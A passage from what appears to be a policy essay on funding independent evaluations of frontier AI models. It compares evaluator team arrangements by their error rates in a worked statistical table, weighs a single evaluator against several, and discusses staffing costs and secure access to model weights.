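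Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, shows how far a company can limit its own control over a body it funds. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. But the money was meant to last six years, and the board's future depends on Meta adding more. An evaluator funded this way can risk displeasing its funder while it has years of funding left, but it has less freedom to do so as the money runs out.

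Clothing brands that sign the International Accord pay for a shared workplace safety programme on a sliding scale, but signing is voluntary. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and the motor industry. One of its committees oversees the research and a separate one reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors.

None of these arrangements combines compulsory fees with the assignment of evaluators who do their own testing. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors and paid them centrally, but with money the researchers raised rather than compulsory fees. The evidence for a pooled fund therefore covers only its separate parts, and a trial with a few developers would be more useful than another analogy.

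### Two teams on one budget

A fund must also decide how to divide each test among teams. Suppose it can afford 400 independent tasks for one model, and a score below 20% counts as a pass. A dangerous model succeeds at 25% of the tasks and a harmless one at 15%. The calculations below assume that teams' errors are independent.

If one team runs all 400 tasks, it wrongly passes the dangerous model about 0.8% of the time. If four teams run 100 tasks each and publish separately, each has a 10% chance of passing it, and the chance that at least one does is about 34%. The developer can then advertise that result. If the four teams pool their results before publishing, the chance falls back to 0.8%.

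The administrator could instead give 300 tasks to a lead team and 100 to a second team, and require both to pass the model. The lead team wrongly passes the dangerous model 1.75% of the time and the second team 9.95% of the time, so both do so only about 0.2% of the time:

0.0175 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.0017

Unfortunately the harmless model now has two chances to fail. A single team of 400 would wrongly fail it about 0.4% of the time. The lead team fails it 1.2% of the time and the second team 10.7% of the time, so at least one of them raises a false alarm in about 12% of cases:

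1 − 0.988 × 0.893 ≈ 0.12

Most of those false alarms come from the second team's small sample, so that team shouldn't have a veto, but its disagreement is still a useful reason to test further. The two teams disagree about 11–12% of the time, whichever model they are testing. Suppose that whenever they disagree, the reserve pays for a third team to run 400 new tasks, and the third team's result decides. The dangerous model then passes 0.3% of the time and the harmless one fails 0.2% of the time. Both error rates are lower than one team running 400 tasks can achieve, and the average number of tasks rises by only about 46.

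The last column of the table is for the case where one team (the lead team, if there is one) uses clumsy prompts, so the dangerous model succeeds at only 15% of that team's tasks.

| How the fund uses the tasks | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model fails | Dangerous model passes if one team is clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 400 | 0.8% | 0.4% | over 99% |
| Four teams of 100, any pass counts | 34% | 0.01% | 92% |
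| Four teams of 100, pooled | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Teams of 300 and 100, both must pass the model | 0.2% | 12% | 10% |
| Teams of 300 and 100, a third team of 400 settles disagreements | 0.3% | 0.2% | 11% |

If the lead team is clumsy, the reserve pays for a third team about 89% of the time. That is expensive, but the administrator learns that something is wrong with one of the methods. Pooling the lead and second teams' results would hide the problem, because the lead team's 300 tasks would outweigh the second team's 100, and the dangerous model would pass about 89% of the time. A small second team is therefore most useful if the administrator looks at its result separately. Pooling works better for teams of similar size.

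To keep the teams' errors independent, the second team should draw its own tasks and check its own grading.

### One evaluator or several

The table's first row shows the statistical case for giving one evaluator a monopoly. A monopoly would also save on setting up software and leave developers with no other evaluator to hire. The single evaluator would learn more about each model than a newcomer could.

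The last column gives the case against a monopoly. If one organisation does all the evaluations, the whole field adopts its habits, and nobody else is in a position to notice flaws such as clumsy prompts. A developer or government that gained control of that organisation would control evaluation across the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a large and varied pool of auditors for these reasons, and because competitors have an incentive to invent better methods.

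Competition can reward leniency when developers choose their own evaluators, as with credit ratings. An administrator that chooses evaluators on the quality of their past work can instead reward them for finding what others missed. But it might also reward low prices, or evaluators whose methods resemble its own, and then competition would produce many firms that all work the same way. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for new entrants and shared methods, and keep those grants separate from contract decisions. This would help a team with an unusual approach survive until it had a track record.

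A lead team with an assigned second team keeps some of the advantages of both. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a lead auditor to coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. Subcontractors fill gaps in expertise, but the lead auditor picks them and can decline to hire them again, so they are a poor check on its work. The administrator should therefore choose the second team. The paper mentions a similar way to inspect auditors, in which a separate auditor repeats an audit with the same access.

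### Staff and secure access

Raising the money may be the easier part. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases for each leading developer, so five developers would produce about 30 models a year. At $1 million each, 30 lead evaluations would cost $30 million a year, and second teams a quarter or a third of the size would bring the total to around $40 million. Koivula and Tlaie's levy would raise $50–250 million from five companies.

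People are harder to find. If every lead evaluation took six people four months, like Apollo's project at OpenAI, 30 evaluations would need 60 full-time staff for a year, and the second teams would need 15–20 more. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the most advanced AI for safety, many of them in government. Far fewer know enough virology to judge a bioweapons test. The paper suggests training university researchers, many of whom have the technical skills and would welcome the income. Until there are more evaluators, a fund might do better to assign strong second teams only to the models that seem most dangerous than to assign weak teams to all 30.

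Each additional team also increases the risk of a leak. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are worth stealing, and an evaluator that works for several rival developers could carry trade secrets between them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned that rising security requirements would make outside access even harder.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by working at the developer's offices on monitored computers, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests and learn the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure testing environments where evaluators can't take the model away and developers can't see what evaluators ask it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only with small models that weren't in commercial use. A lead team and a second team could share one environment, which would leave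 fewer places where a leak could start. But any fault in it could then affect both teams' tests, so the second team should at least check that the model inside is the one the developer plans to release.
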